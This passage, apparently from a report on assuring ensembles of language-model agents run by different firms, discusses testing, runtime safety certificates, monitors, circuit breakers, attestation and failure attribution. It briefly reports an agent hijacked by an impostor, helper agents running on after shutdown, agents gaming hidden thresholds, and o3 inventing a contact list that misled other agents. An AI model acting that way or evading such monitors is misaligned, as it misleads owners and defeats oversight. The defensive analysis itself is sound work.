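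They also recommend that firms move from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then to a limited pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. At each stage the firm can check the predictions it made from the previous one. If the failure rate was 1% in the sandbox but is 5% in the pilot, the firm should find out why before going further. However, a pilot can understate the failure rate, because people watch it more closely than they will watch the finished system and may correct mistakes that would later go uncorrected.

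Valid test results can become outdated as the market around an agent changes. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it has to compete with dozens of them for scarce places. The agent itself contributes to the change, because the others adapt to its arrival. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the simulated market regularly and keeping a fixed internal baseline, so that the firm can tell whether its own agent has changed.

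Even if an agent behaves well in a joint sandbox test with its real partners, it may behave differently once its owner has something to gain. One example is enough to show that an agent can cheat, but a tester would have to try everything to show that it can't.

### Are test partners too much alike?

Reid and colleagues mention testing an agent against a copy of itself in place of a stranger. In the purchase example, this would probably hide the problem, because a copy of the buyer's agent playing the supplier might also count in single bottles, and every trial would then succeed.

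Similar partners also add less evidence than their number suggests. If the outcomes with any two of *k* partners have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average score the partners are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. The correlations that Patel and colleagues measured concern errors on tasks, not behaviour as a partner, but they illustrate the effect. At 0.42, their figure for copies of one model, 20 test partners are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than 2.4. At 0.08, their figure for different model families, 20 partners are worth about eight.

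One reply is that real partners will be alike too. Reid and colleagues expect agents from different firms to rely on the same few commercial models. Testing copies of those models together could then give a fairly realistic picture of the blind spots they share. The test could be harsher than real use if real groups are more mixed.

This reply works for failures that come from the model, but the mistake over bottles came mainly from the supplier's catalogue. Two agents can run on the same model and still have different catalogues, instructions, tools and response times, so a tester should vary these as well as the model. Having other people build the partners would be better still, because designers are unlikely to vary an assumption they have never noticed. Reid and colleagues describe early research on shared arenas that could supply such partners, with independent organisations entering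 their own agents.

### What developers disclose

A firm that cannot test a stranger's agent might look for test results from the company that made the agent's model. Anderson found that system cards contain almost no multi-agent evaluations, so they offer little help. Anthropic has published more informative experiments, including those with the scouts and the job queue, in a separate report on multi-agent systems.

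Some single-agent findings in system cards also matter for testing groups. According to Reid and colleagues, the card for Anthropic's Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to write reasoning that people cannot follow, which appeared after the company optimised it for performance. Testers often work out why a group failed by reading what its agents wrote, so such a model may be harder to diagnose.

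To be useful to other owners, a published interaction test would need to state which partners the model met, how long they interacted, which faults the testers injected, and how scores with familiar and held-out partners compared. Even a system card with all these details would describe only the model. The supplier's agent also has its own catalogue, instructions and tools, which the model's developer has probably never seen.

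## Can an ensemble be assured at the moment its agents join?

If a firm cannot test a stranger's agent beforehand, its own agent and the stranger's might exchange evidence when they meet and use it to decide whether they can work together. Engineers have developed this idea for farm machines, medical devices and robots, which also have to work with equipment from unfamiliar manufacturers.

### Why a finished assurance case lapses

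An assurance case begins with a claim about a system and divides it into smaller claims that are easier to support. Evidence, such as test results or a mathematical analysis, supports each smaller claim. The case also includes the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims and the conditions under which that reasoning holds.

Schmerl and colleagues describe a news website that must answer every request within two seconds. Its engineers design one version for up to 5,000 requests a second and another for 5,000 to 10,000, and support each with a performance analysis and component tests. They also need to show that the site switches versions within one second when the load changes. If 12,000 requests a second arrive, the test results remain true, but the assurance case no longer supports the two-second claim because the load is outside its stated conditions.

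A change of membership has the same effect. If the buyer's firm had built an assurance case for purchases from one supplier, its evidence about that supplier's agent would not apply to a new supplier's agent. More generally, Schneider points out in *Safety in Open Systems* that established safety methods assume complete knowledge of the systems and their surroundings.

Trapp and Schneider explain in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* (2014) that a safety certificate is usually valid for one configuration, so even a single change requires a new certification. In aviation, recertifying a system after a small change can cost as much as the original certification, or more. Manufacturers can reduce the cost by certifying components separately, but a human expert still has to combine the results and judge the whole system, and nobody does this when agents meet at run time.

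### A case that the systems build themselves

Rushby proposes that systems build a joint assurance case as they connect. Each would provide, in machine-readable form, the terms it uses, a model of its behaviour, its assumptions and guarantees, and its own assurance case. At first, an "integration app" would supply the purpose of the combination, because recognising each other does not give two devices anything new to do.

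The systems have to agree on terms before they can compare anything else. ONISTT, a project at SRI, Rushby's research institute, automatically produced adapters between message streams that used different units, accuracies or time formats. It could also determine that two systems were too different for the task. Its main use was to connect live and virtual systems for military training.

Software would then use the contract reasoning described earlier to check whether each system's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions. If they don't, it could try to build an adapter or a monitor. A monitor is a separate program that watches the system and raises an alarm or halts it when a stated condition fails. An automated theorem prover would check that the result meets the safety claim, and the proof would become part of the joint case.

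The search for an adapter alternates between guessing and checking. A person supplies a template with blanks, and the software looks for values that work for every possible input. In the purchase, an adapter could convert an order for q bottles into A · q + B cases. The software needs values of A and B for which

24 · (A · q + B) = q

holds whenever q is a multiple of 24.

Suppose the software starts with A = 1 and B = 0, the supplier's mistaken reading. The check fails for q = 24, because 24 cases contain 576 bottles. The software then considers only values with 24A + B = 1. It might try A = 0 and B = 1, which always orders one case, and this fails for q = 48. The two failures leave only A = 1/24 and B = 0, which passes the check for every q. Each failure rules out other combinations as well, so the software doesn't have to try them all.

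The proof depends on the supplier's description correctly giving 24 bottles per case. If the description wrongly gave 12, the software would still find an adapter that passed its check, and the buyer would receive twice as many bottles as it ordered. In *Automated Integration of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems*, Rushby (2017) accepts that the method still needs human experts, who would write the models and arguments that each system brings with it instead of designing the combined system.

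Rushby (2016) explains in *Assurance in the Internet of Things And for Automated Driving* that monitors can support strong claims because they can be very simple. An engineer cannot just multiply the failure rates of two programs, because the programs may share a weakness. However, verification can give grounds for believing that a simple monitor has no faults. The engineer can then multiply the chance that the main system fails by the chance that the monitor is faulty. (Rushby's slide has "fault-free" in this formula, but it should be "faulty".) If an agent attempts a wrong payment once in 100 purchases and there is a 5% chance that the monitor has a fault, a wrong payment gets through at most once in 2,000 purchases. This assumes that the condition the monitor checks covers every kind of wrong payment.

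### The pain-relief pump and the oxygen sensor

A pain-relief pump gives a hospital patient a dose of medication when the patient presses a button. To prevent an overdose, the pump has a built-in limit, which a nurse can adjust. The limit is cautious, so some patients stay in pain unnecessarily. A pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in the patient's blood, can detect signs of an overdose. In Rushby's example, an app uses the oximeter's readings to adjust the pump's limit, which could make the treatment safer and more effective.

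The joint case has to show that both devices are attached to the same patient and interpret the measurements the same way. It also has to cover a lost connection. If the app blocks the button when an overdose seems near, losing the connection could remove that protection. If the pump instead needs the app's approval for every dose, losing the connection may leave the patient in pain but does not make an overdose more likely. In either design, a fault in the app must not be able to trigger a dose.

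The buyer's firm has a similar choice about payments. It can have the bank's agent pay unless the firm's finance software objects, or wait until the software approves. If the link between the two fails, the agent would pay a wrong bill under the first rule but would only pay late under the second. Approvals should also expire, because the agent might otherwise act on one that the finance software gave before the order changed.

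### Four levels of assurance at run time

Trapp and Schneider distinguish four levels according to how much of the safety engineers' work the systems take over. They surveyed existing research in 2014, and in a 2016 lecture Rushby gave his own view of what was feasible.

| Level | What the systems do when they meet | Research in 2014 | Rushby's view in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates | Compare guarantees and conditions that experts approved in advance | One approach | Feasible today |
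| Safety cases | Re-examine the argument for safety and repeat planned checks | Useful parts, but no complete approach | Feasible "tomorrow" |
| Verification | Devise new checks, and perhaps find and remove faults | None | Feasible soon |
| Hazard analysis | Look for new dangers and revise the safety goals | None | Infeasible today |

The two views of verification are closer than they look, because Rushby has an easier task in mind. When one system cannot meet another's assumptions, he asks only for a monitor or adapter that excludes the troublesome cases. Trapp and Schneider want the system itself to determine which new tests it needs. They also place conditional guarantees at the certificate level, whereas in Rushby's 2017 version that level covers only systems that are safe in any environment.

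The laser and the anaesthesia machine need the highest level, at least until somebody has recognised the risk of fire. In 2017 Rushby suggested that software could find such dangers by searching models. The laser's model would list the laser as a source of energy, the anaesthesia machine's model would include a large flow of oxygen, and a shared model of the environment would contain the rule that energy and abundant oxygen can cause a fire. The search would only need to show that a fire was possible, not calculate when it would start. An industry could maintain the shared model and add a rule after every accident.

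Rushby admits he had never built such a system and knew of nobody who had. The search could also find only new combinations of dangers that somebody had already described. For purchasing agents, the shared model might contain a rule that different pack sizes combined with automatic payment can lead to a large overpayment. Until someone thought of that rule, the search would have missed the problem with the bottles.

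Trapp and Schneider expected the authorities to accept certificates most readily, because human experts would still do nearly all the reasoning in advance. The higher levels let systems adapt to situations that nobody anticipated, but they leave more of the safety argument to software.

### Certificates for tractors and balers

A round baler is pulled across a field by a tractor and rolls cut hay into bales. Modern balers can take control of the tractor's speed and steering. *B-space* (Schneider and Trapp, 2018) reported that the automated systems on the market worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had analysed together. Testing every possible pair would have cost too much.

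Their alternative is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, which lists the guarantees a machine can give and the conditions for each. Some conditions are demands on other machines, while others are "runtime evidence" that the machine checks during operation, such as its location. Safety experts or an authorised body examine the argument and issue the certificate before anybody sells the machine. At run time, software only has to work out which conditions are true.

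In the worked example, the baler's manufacturer has to prevent the tractor from accelerating by itself while it stands still. Near houses, where bystanders are likely, the manufacturer demands a high integrity level, called d, which means more rigorous design and checking. The lower level c is enough in a remote field. In simplified form, the rule is

full automation = d or (c and remote field).

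If neither part is true, the baler falls back to a basic guarantee and cannot steer the tractor or start it from a standstill. Machines that depend on no others evaluate their certificates first, then pass the results up to the baler's application, which selects the best guarantee available.

The farmer can stop the tractor while the machines run these checks, and can confirm some conditions by hand. Cars that negotiate the right of way at a crossroads would have to finish their checks while moving. Purchasing agents are more like the tractor, because a purchase can usually wait a few seconds, or even until a person approves it.

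*Overture*, a 2022 guide from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where Schneider and Trapp developed the method, distinguishes two checks. When the machines connect, software checks whether their certificates are compatible by comparing the type of service, the unit and the range of values. While the machines work, monitors keep checking whether the conditions are currently true.

The guide applies this to a robot that works beside a person. A laser scanner guarantees a minimum time before somebody can reach the robot, assuming that people move at up to 1.6 metres a second. If the scanner's zone extends 0.8 metres beyond the distance its own delays require, it can guarantee 0.5 seconds, less any network delay. A robot that needs 0.7 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.4 seconds from reduced speed may then run only at reduced speed. The two manufacturers need not have tested each other's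 machines, but they must use the same definition of the guaranteed time.

Schneider and Trapp say that such certificates mainly suit "closed ecosystems", in which everybody follows common rules and engineers know how the machines may interact, even if they don't know which machines will meet. A marketplace that binds its members to common terms could be a closed ecosystem. In an open ecosystem, nobody can write a general safety concept in advance because the kinds of system and their interactions are unknown. Buying from a supplier on the public web is usually closer to an open ecosystem.

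### Which levels have engineers achieved?

Work on certificates has progressed the furthest. Schneider and Trapp said in 2018 that several industrial applications had used them, with independent certification bodies involved. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amorim, Ratasich and colleagues, 2018) applied an extended version to an automotive case study in which the system could also reconfigure itself. By 2022, Fraunhofer IESE had software that compared certificates and generated monitors from them. However, its robot was a demonstrator, and the guide warns that the robot operating system in its sample program is unsuitable for safety-critical use.

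Researchers have achieved much less at the higher levels. Certificates already include some checks during operation, and monitors can provide part of what Rushby wanted from verification. Sorokos, Aslansefat and colleagues (2019), in *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, proposed a way to analyse safety when vehicles reconfigure themselves, but only as a concept. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, still listed safety assurance among the significant engineering challenges for cooperating automated systems. None of these works demonstrates the complete hazard analysis that a group of unfamiliar systems would need.

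### A contract for the purchase

The four firms in the running example could adopt the certificate level if they agreed on the unit, the quantity and the authority to pay, as in the contract below. The contract's limit is 1,400 bottles, the two weeks' supply that fits on the buyer's shelves.

| Subject | What the buyer's firm guarantees | What the other firm guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Every order gives the quantity in single bottles and is a multiple of 24 | The supplier confirms the number of cases, the bottles per case and the total number of bottles |
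| Quantity limit | No order exceeds 1,400 bottles | The supplier ships no more bottles than the order states |
| Authority to pay | Only its finance software approves payments, up to $3,000 per order, with a signature over the order number, amount and account | The bank pays only the approved amount, once per order number, to the approved account |

The buyer's agent's first order, for 1,200 bottles, is now unambiguous. If the supplier's agent still treats it as 1,200 cases, the total in its confirmation reveals the mistake. If the buyer's software misses that, the payment limit still blocks the $57,600 bill, which is far above it. The contract also stops a second payment for the same order, as well as an order for 12,000 bottles, which would have passed a check that only made sure the message fields agreed.

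An adapter for these terms needs each product's pack size as well as a standard table of units. The software in the Fraunhofer guide can safely convert between metres and millimetres because a metre always contains 1,000 millimetres, but a case contains 24 bottles of this product and perhaps 12 of another. The contract therefore has to name a trusted source for the pack size, and somebody has to keep that source correct.

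Many errors fit within the contract:

- The buyer's agent may order 120 bottles when the firm needs 1,200, or choose the wrong cleaning fluid.
- It may send ten orders for 1,200 bottles with different order numbers. The supplier could then deliver 12,000 bottles for $24,000 without breaking any clause. A limit on total orders per fortnight would prevent this.
- The supplier's agent may promise the same stock to two buyers, because the contract covers each order separately.
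- The supplier may send a correct confirmation and never ship the goods.

The limits also block some sensible purchases. If the firm wants 2,000 bottles before a price rise, a person has to approve an exception.

The contract could have several levels, as the baler's certificate does. The buyer's firm might allow automatic payments of up to $3,000 to approved suppliers and up to $200 to others. If the firm's finance software is unreachable, its agent could still ask for prices but not buy anything. A supplier that doesn't support the contract would then be a nuisance for the buyer but not a serious danger.

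### What is different about language-model agents?

The payment clauses work with any language model because ordinary software enforces them. The finance software compares numbers regardless of why the agent requested a payment, so the monitor is a better subject for proof than the agent.

A theorem prover could not check a clause that required the agent to "understand the customer's request" or "negotiate fairly", because nobody has a complete specification of either. In his 2016 lecture, Rushby remarked that systems based on machine learning offer "almost no purchase for assurance". He was discussing self-driving cars, and researchers have since learned much more about testing such systems. But testing covers only a sample of an agent's possible inputs, while a proof would have to cover all of them.

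Rushby also expected difficulties when highly adaptive or intelligent systems connect. He compared these difficulties to aircraft accidents in which the crew and the automatic systems each had too little insight into the other's state and intentions. Such systems might need to exchange intentions as well as measurements. Language-model agents can easily send a partner their plan, but the partner cannot prove from the text that the sender will follow it.

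Agents can instead offer statistical guarantees, such as a failure rate below 1% for each of the four agents in the purchase. Each owner needs 300 test runs without a failure to make that claim with 95% confidence. Each claim then has up to a 5% risk of being wrong, so confidence that all four are true may be only 80%. For 95% confidence in all four together, each owner would need about 436 runs without a failure.

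Conditional certificates are compatible with statistical guarantees. A certificate needs a true-or-false answer, so the parties could agree to count a guarantee as true below a certain failure rate. A new partner may also send inputs unlike those in the test, which is harder to handle. A monitor can't check that a supplier's message resembles those in a test set as easily as it can check that an order is below 1,400 bottles.

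### Can an unknown agent's description be trusted?

Somebody qualified has to examine the manufacturer's argument that the tractor is safe and issue the certificate, but an agent card contains whatever the agent's owner wrote in it. A supplier could list support for orders in single bottles without having any software that converts them.

Researchers who study self-integrating systems recognised this problem before language-model agents became common. In *Self-improving System Integration*, Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2018) describe systems without a central authority, in which members join and leave freely and some may be malicious. One response is to let members rate one another, form trusted communities, and exclude those that misbehave. Reputation can help a buyer choose between suppliers, but Trapp and Schneider, discussing one such project, say certification would not be possible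 on that basis. The supplier may also have replaced the model that earned the good reputation.

More recent work offers other kinds of evidence, each of which settles a different question:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The holder of a certain digital key published this description | Whether the description is true |
| Signed permission to buy | The key's holder approved these terms | Whether the person understood or wanted them |
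| Hardware attestation | A machine loaded a particular version of some software | Whether that software behaves well |
| Enforced behavioural contract | The actions that a monitor checked met the written rules | Anything that the rules omit or the monitor cannot see |

Agent2Agent lets an owner sign its agent card so that others can detect changes to it. The signature connects the card to a key, but somebody still has to confirm which firm holds the key. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an impostor took control of an agent by copying its owner's display name. This kind of identity check would have stopped the impostor, but it would not have kept an honest supplier from misreading the order.

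The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025, adds signed "mandates" that record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The mandates could support the clause on authority to pay, but they would not stop an agent from relying on misleading product descriptions when it fills a cart that the customer then signs.

Attestation provides evidence about the platform. As a machine starts, its hardware calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The buyer's agent can then compare the hash with a list of approved versions. If the supplier had replaced its software overnight, the hash would no longer match, so attestation would solve part of the problem of silent updates.

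Attestation works less well if the supplier rents its model from an AI company. The supplier's machine can attest to the software that calls the model, but the AI company would have to attest to the model separately. The supplier's catalogue also changes too often to be checked against a fixed list of approved hashes, so the catalogue could lead the agent to misread the order even if the attestation were correct.

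Attestation also assumes that the machine's owner cannot extract its keys. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, recovered such keys from server processors by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which an unknown supplier may well have. With a stolen key, the supplier could forge an attestation that looks genuine.

Behavioural contracts concern what an agent does, whoever owns it. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language in which developers write rules for language-model agents. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as blocking the action or asking a person. The buyer's firm could use such rules to limit its own agent's payments. It could use them to control the supplier's agent only if the supplier agreed to run the monitor that enforces them and could prove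 that it had done so.

A monitor enforces the wrong requirements if the agent that writes its rules misreads the request, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The firm should therefore take its quantity and payment limits from its own records, and not ask the purchasing agent to write them for each order.

An independent laboratory could test the supplier's agent with many partners and certify that exact version, and attestation could then show that the supplier was running it. This would give the buyer a better reason to trust the agent than its owner's description. But the certificate would lapse with every update, so if the supplier changed its software each week, the laboratory would have to repeat the tests each week or decide which changes were too small to matter.

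## Who can stop, trace and answer for a failure that crosses owners?

Suppose the buyer's firm discovers the order for 1,200 cases while the truck is on the road. The firm has to limit the damage, find out what went wrong and settle who pays, but it controls only one of the four agents and holds only part of the records.

### Four ways to contain a failure

A circuit breaker halts activity when some measure crosses a threshold. The buyer's firm could build one for its own agent by counting the agent's actions, spending and tool calls, suspending the agent if any count exceeded its limit, and having a person decide when to restart it. A marketplace could do the same for the combined activity of its members, slowing everyone first and pausing trade only if the total kept rising. Reid and colleagues want the marketplace to hide its thresholds so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them,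 but this would also keep honest members from planning around a halt.

Spending and rate limits block an action before it happens, but the agent has to work from the current limit. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a firm authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Checking again just before committing would have prevented this. Delegation can also defeat a limit. If an agent with a $3,000 limit starts five helpers that each inherit it, the helpers can spend $15,000 together, so the owner should divide the $3,000 among them.

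To isolate a suspect agent, its owner withdraws its tools and credentials, closes its message channels and preserves its records, but the agent's errors may survive elsewhere. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent was asked to look it up and created an empty file with the list's name. Disconnecting o3 would not have removed this file, and agents that came across it took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

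Actions are easiest to reverse inside one firm, where software can return the agents and databases to a saved state. Across firms, each completed action needs another to compensate for it. The buyer would have to ask the bank to recall the payment, the carrier to turn the truck round, and the supplier to take back the cases. Any of them could refuse or charge a fee, and the supplier may already have ordered replacement stock. Nobody can reliably recall confidential data once another firm's agent has it. A marketplace can make reversal easier by adding a cooling-off period before each purchase becomes final, but this slows trade.

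Who can trigger these measures depends on the rules that connect the owners:

| Measure | One owner | Shared framework | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The owner, for the whole system | Each owner for its own agent; the framework's operator for everyone | Each owner, for its own agent |
| Spending or rate limit | The owner, for every agent | Each owner; the operator can add caps on shared services | Each owner; a service can also limit the requests it accepts |
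| Isolation | The owner can disconnect any agent | The operator can suspend a member's agent | Other owners can only refuse to deal with the agent |
| Reversal | The owner, for effects inside the firm | The parties, under agreed cancellation and dispute rules | The parties by consent, or a court |

### How can stopping an agent start a cascade?

An agent may start helper agents to do parts of its work. If its owner shuts it down and the signal does not reach the helpers, they keep running without supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should automatically shut down its helpers, and that each helper should have a time limit in case the signal fails. Neither measure covers another firm's agent that has accepted part of the work, so the carrier's agent would still deliver the cases after the buyer's agent had stopped.

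Stopping one agent can also overload the others. Suppose five agents share 450 requests an hour, or 90 each, and each has a circuit breaker that trips above 100. If an operator isolates one agent, the other four receive 112.5 requests each and all their breakers trip. The whole service stops, although only one agent was suspect and every breaker worked as designed. The remaining four could have handled a total of 400 requests an hour or fewer.

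Customers' agents may also react to a stoppage. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few large sellers, such as insurers, where one small price cut makes a large number of customers' agents switch to the same seller at once. That seller raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all switch again. Suspending a large seller could plausibly trigger the same kind of mass switching.

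When there is time, a safer way to stop an agent is to have it refuse new work, finish or cancel what it has started, and notify its partners before it shuts down. If the agent is paying wrong invoices, its owner cannot wait that long, but could block the payments at once and let the agent wind down its other work.

### What must a shared record contain?

In the purchase, both firms' logs would show "quantity: 1200", with no obvious error. To find the cause, an investigator would also need to check the buyer's stock records and the supplier's catalogue for what the number meant to each firm.

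*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full record should contain. For the whole task, it includes the original request, the agents' settings and the system's design. For each step, it includes the position in the sequence, the agent's identity, everything the agent received, what it produced, and its tool calls with their results. Reid and colleagues would add what the agent inferred from each message. In the purchase, an entry such as "customer wants 1,200 cases" would have exposed the misreading, though a model's account of its own reasoning is not always accurate.

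A record that several owners contribute to needs a separate identity for each running copy of an agent and a link from that identity to someone who answers for it. Such links are often missing. On Moltbook, according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million agents. Each firm should also sign its part of the record so that others can detect later changes. The signature commits the firm to the entry but does not prove that the event happened. Differences between the firms' clocks can also make the order of events unclear. If two buyers order the last cases one second apart and the clocks differ by three seconds, no one can tell from the logs who ordered first.

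An error can be hard to trace even with a complete record, because agents reword claims as they pass them on. Xie and colleagues therefore count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without that claim. By this test, the $57,600 payment depends on the figure of 1,200 cases even if the number of cases doesn't appear in the payment record. Taint tracing makes such dependencies easier to find by tagging each piece of data with its origin and carrying the tag through every later step. It works across the purchase only if all four firms preserve the tags.

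Some failures have no decisive step. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. When five agents in the shared warehouse each ordered half the shortage, even a perfect record would show only five reasonable orders and a growing imbalance.

### How accurately can software find the cause?

Researchers have tried to automate the investigation by giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking it which agent and which step caused the failure. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) use a common definition of the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is less precise than naming the step, because an agent may act many times in one run.

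*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. Models that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues later found that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 cases, because the logs recorded the agents' outputs but not their inputs.

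The TraceElephant benchmark has full records of 220 failed runs from three systems. The table gives average results for a method that lets a model search the record of a run.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs and the task's correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Full record and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, the correct answer and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
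| Full record without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |

Even with a full record and the correct answer, a firm that suspended the agent the method named would suspend the wrong one about a third of the time. An outside investigator of the purchase would probably have only the other agents' outputs, and could not rerun their software. People also find the task difficult. Before the expert annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the software's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases where experts could reasonably disagree.

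The two benchmarks gave conflicting results on how a model should read the record. In the 2025 study, reading a log piece by piece helped to locate the step. On TraceElephant, reading everything at once gave 28.1% accuracy for the step, compared with 16.7% for piece by piece. Newer models may handle long records better, but the two studies also used different records, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

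BLADE traces failures by examining handoffs between steps. For each step, it selects up to two earlier steps that the agent probably relied on, then has a model judge whether the agent used their information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but a later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The error began with that misreading, and later steps only passed it on. Across five sets containing 1,228 failed runs, BLADE identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did by reading the whole record.

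The answer also depends on the definition of responsibility. Under the definition Guo and colleagues use, the decisive error in the purchase is arguably the buyer's order, because adding the unit would have prevented the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues move the blame to a later agent if its explicit job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. None of the four agents had the job of checking the pack size, so it is unclear whether this rule would move the blame.

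### Can software repair only the affected part?

A diagnosis also helps to resume the work without starting over. Dittany, the system that Sun and colleagues used to check a travel plan against its budget, does this inside a single application. It maps which results each later step needs, so it can keep the results that are still valid. If a step failed even though its inputs were adequate, Dittany corrects or repeats that step. Otherwise, it adds new work and revises the unfinished steps that depend on it. For the travel plan, it kept the route and transport, searched for lodging again, and brought the total down to $2,700.

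Dittany needed both kinds of repair to raise the share of tasks completed correctly from 58% to 85%. With only single-step repairs, the share was 53%, lower than with no repair. When Dittany could only add or revise work, it was 69%. A simpler method, which returned to a saved state and reran everything after it, reached 58%, the same as with no repair. Dittany processed about 18% more text than the applications did without repair, and 13% less than the rerun method.

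Repair can also break tasks that would have succeeded. Dittany succeeded on 2,838 of the 3,779 tasks that failed without it (75%), but failed on 431 of the 5,221 that succeeded without it (8%). At these rates, it would break more tasks than it fixed in a system that fails on fewer than about 10% of its tasks. Some of the 431 failures may reflect ordinary variation between two runs, in which case that threshold is lower.

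In the purchase, such a system could correct the quantity and keep the valid product code and address. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that effects outside the application can prevent a repair. Dittany could not bring back the truck, and it would need the supplier's permission to give the supplier's agent more work.

### Who answers for the loss?

The buyer has paid $55,200 too much. It can argue that all its quantities are in single bottles, and the supplier can reply that its catalogue lists only cases. A rule that put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily might not settle the dispute, since either firm could have prevented it by adding a word to its message.

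Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance to named roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its payments, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive mistake. Their map of who can act then follows the three tiers. A firm that governs every agent can assign these roles itself. Firms under a shared framework can agree on what their terms mean, who arbitrates and what evidence counts, while the framework's operator runs the shared identity service and log. In an open environment, a firm can limit its own agents and adopt voluntary standards, but several tasks fall to nobody:

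- No body can issue and revoke identities for all agents. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted issuer does. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated security certificates to websites, as the closest precedent. Revocation is harder, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to warn everyone who might still accept a cancelled credential.
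- No single operator can halt a cascade that runs across several platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried and interrupted other people's business.
- Nobody has a view of the whole population of agents from which to notice that a few of them are gaining disproportionate influence.
- When harm comes from many reasonable actions, there may be no decisive contributor from whom the victim can recover the loss.

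### What do the EU AI Act and US standards require?

Reid and colleagues leave the legal questions to lawyers and regulators. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Each firm in the purchase is probably the deployer of its own agent, and some may be providers too. But on a plain reading, the ensemble has no provider, because nobody developed it or put it into service as a system.

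The Act does deal with interactions through the individual members. Providers of high-risk systems must document how their system can interact with other AI systems and, where relevant, analyse those interactions once it is on the market. They must also report serious incidents once they establish a causal link with their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider with only its own logs may struggle to establish either. These duties would probably not apply to the purchase, because the high-risk category mainly covers regulated products and listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

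In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under it, each organisation should manage the risks of third-party software and prepare for failures in third-party systems, so it too relies on the individual members of a group. In early 2026, NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents that covers security, identity and interoperability, among other subjects. Such standards could help owners recognise one another's agents, but would not by themselves make anyone responsible for the group.

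### Shared infrastructure or known counterparties?

One remedy is to build the missing identity services and shared logs and to make incident reports mandatory. Public databases mostly record AI incidents that have already been in the news, and Reid and colleagues expect concerns about reputation to keep less publicized failures out of them. Reporting such a failure, for example a mistake over pack sizes, could warn other suppliers before they make the same mistake. A marketplace can make reporting a condition of membership, but in an open environment only a government could require it.

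Somebody has to pay for this infrastructure, and it creates risks of its own. Checking who stands behind each agent takes money and personal data, and shared logs may reveal prices and customers. An agent with many identities can give itself good reviews in a reputation system, and an attacker who compromises a shared registry of tools can reach every agent that relies on it. If firms had to report the cause of each incident and relied on current automated methods to find it, many of the reports would be wrong.

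The alternative is to restrict agents to known counterparties, a few tools and narrow tasks. A firm can do this today without anyone's agreement, but it gives up some useful offers. If suppliers' prices were spread evenly between $40 and $60 a case, the lowest of five approved suppliers' offers would average about $43.33, and the lowest of fifty on the open web about $40.39. On an order of 50 cases, the restriction would cost the buyer about $147. If the buyer could recover none of the $55,200, the restriction would pay for itself by preventing one such mistake in about 375 orders.

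Known counterparties can also fail. An approved supplier may replace its model, or start using an agent where the buyer expects a person. If many firms deal only with suppliers they already know, new suppliers will struggle to win customers.

If the buyer's software blocks any payment above $3,000, the firm can lose at most $3,000 on one order. The restriction then has to prevent a loss of that size about once in every 20 orders to be worth $147 each time. A firm with reliable limits on each payment and on the total therefore risks less by letting its agent deal with strangers.
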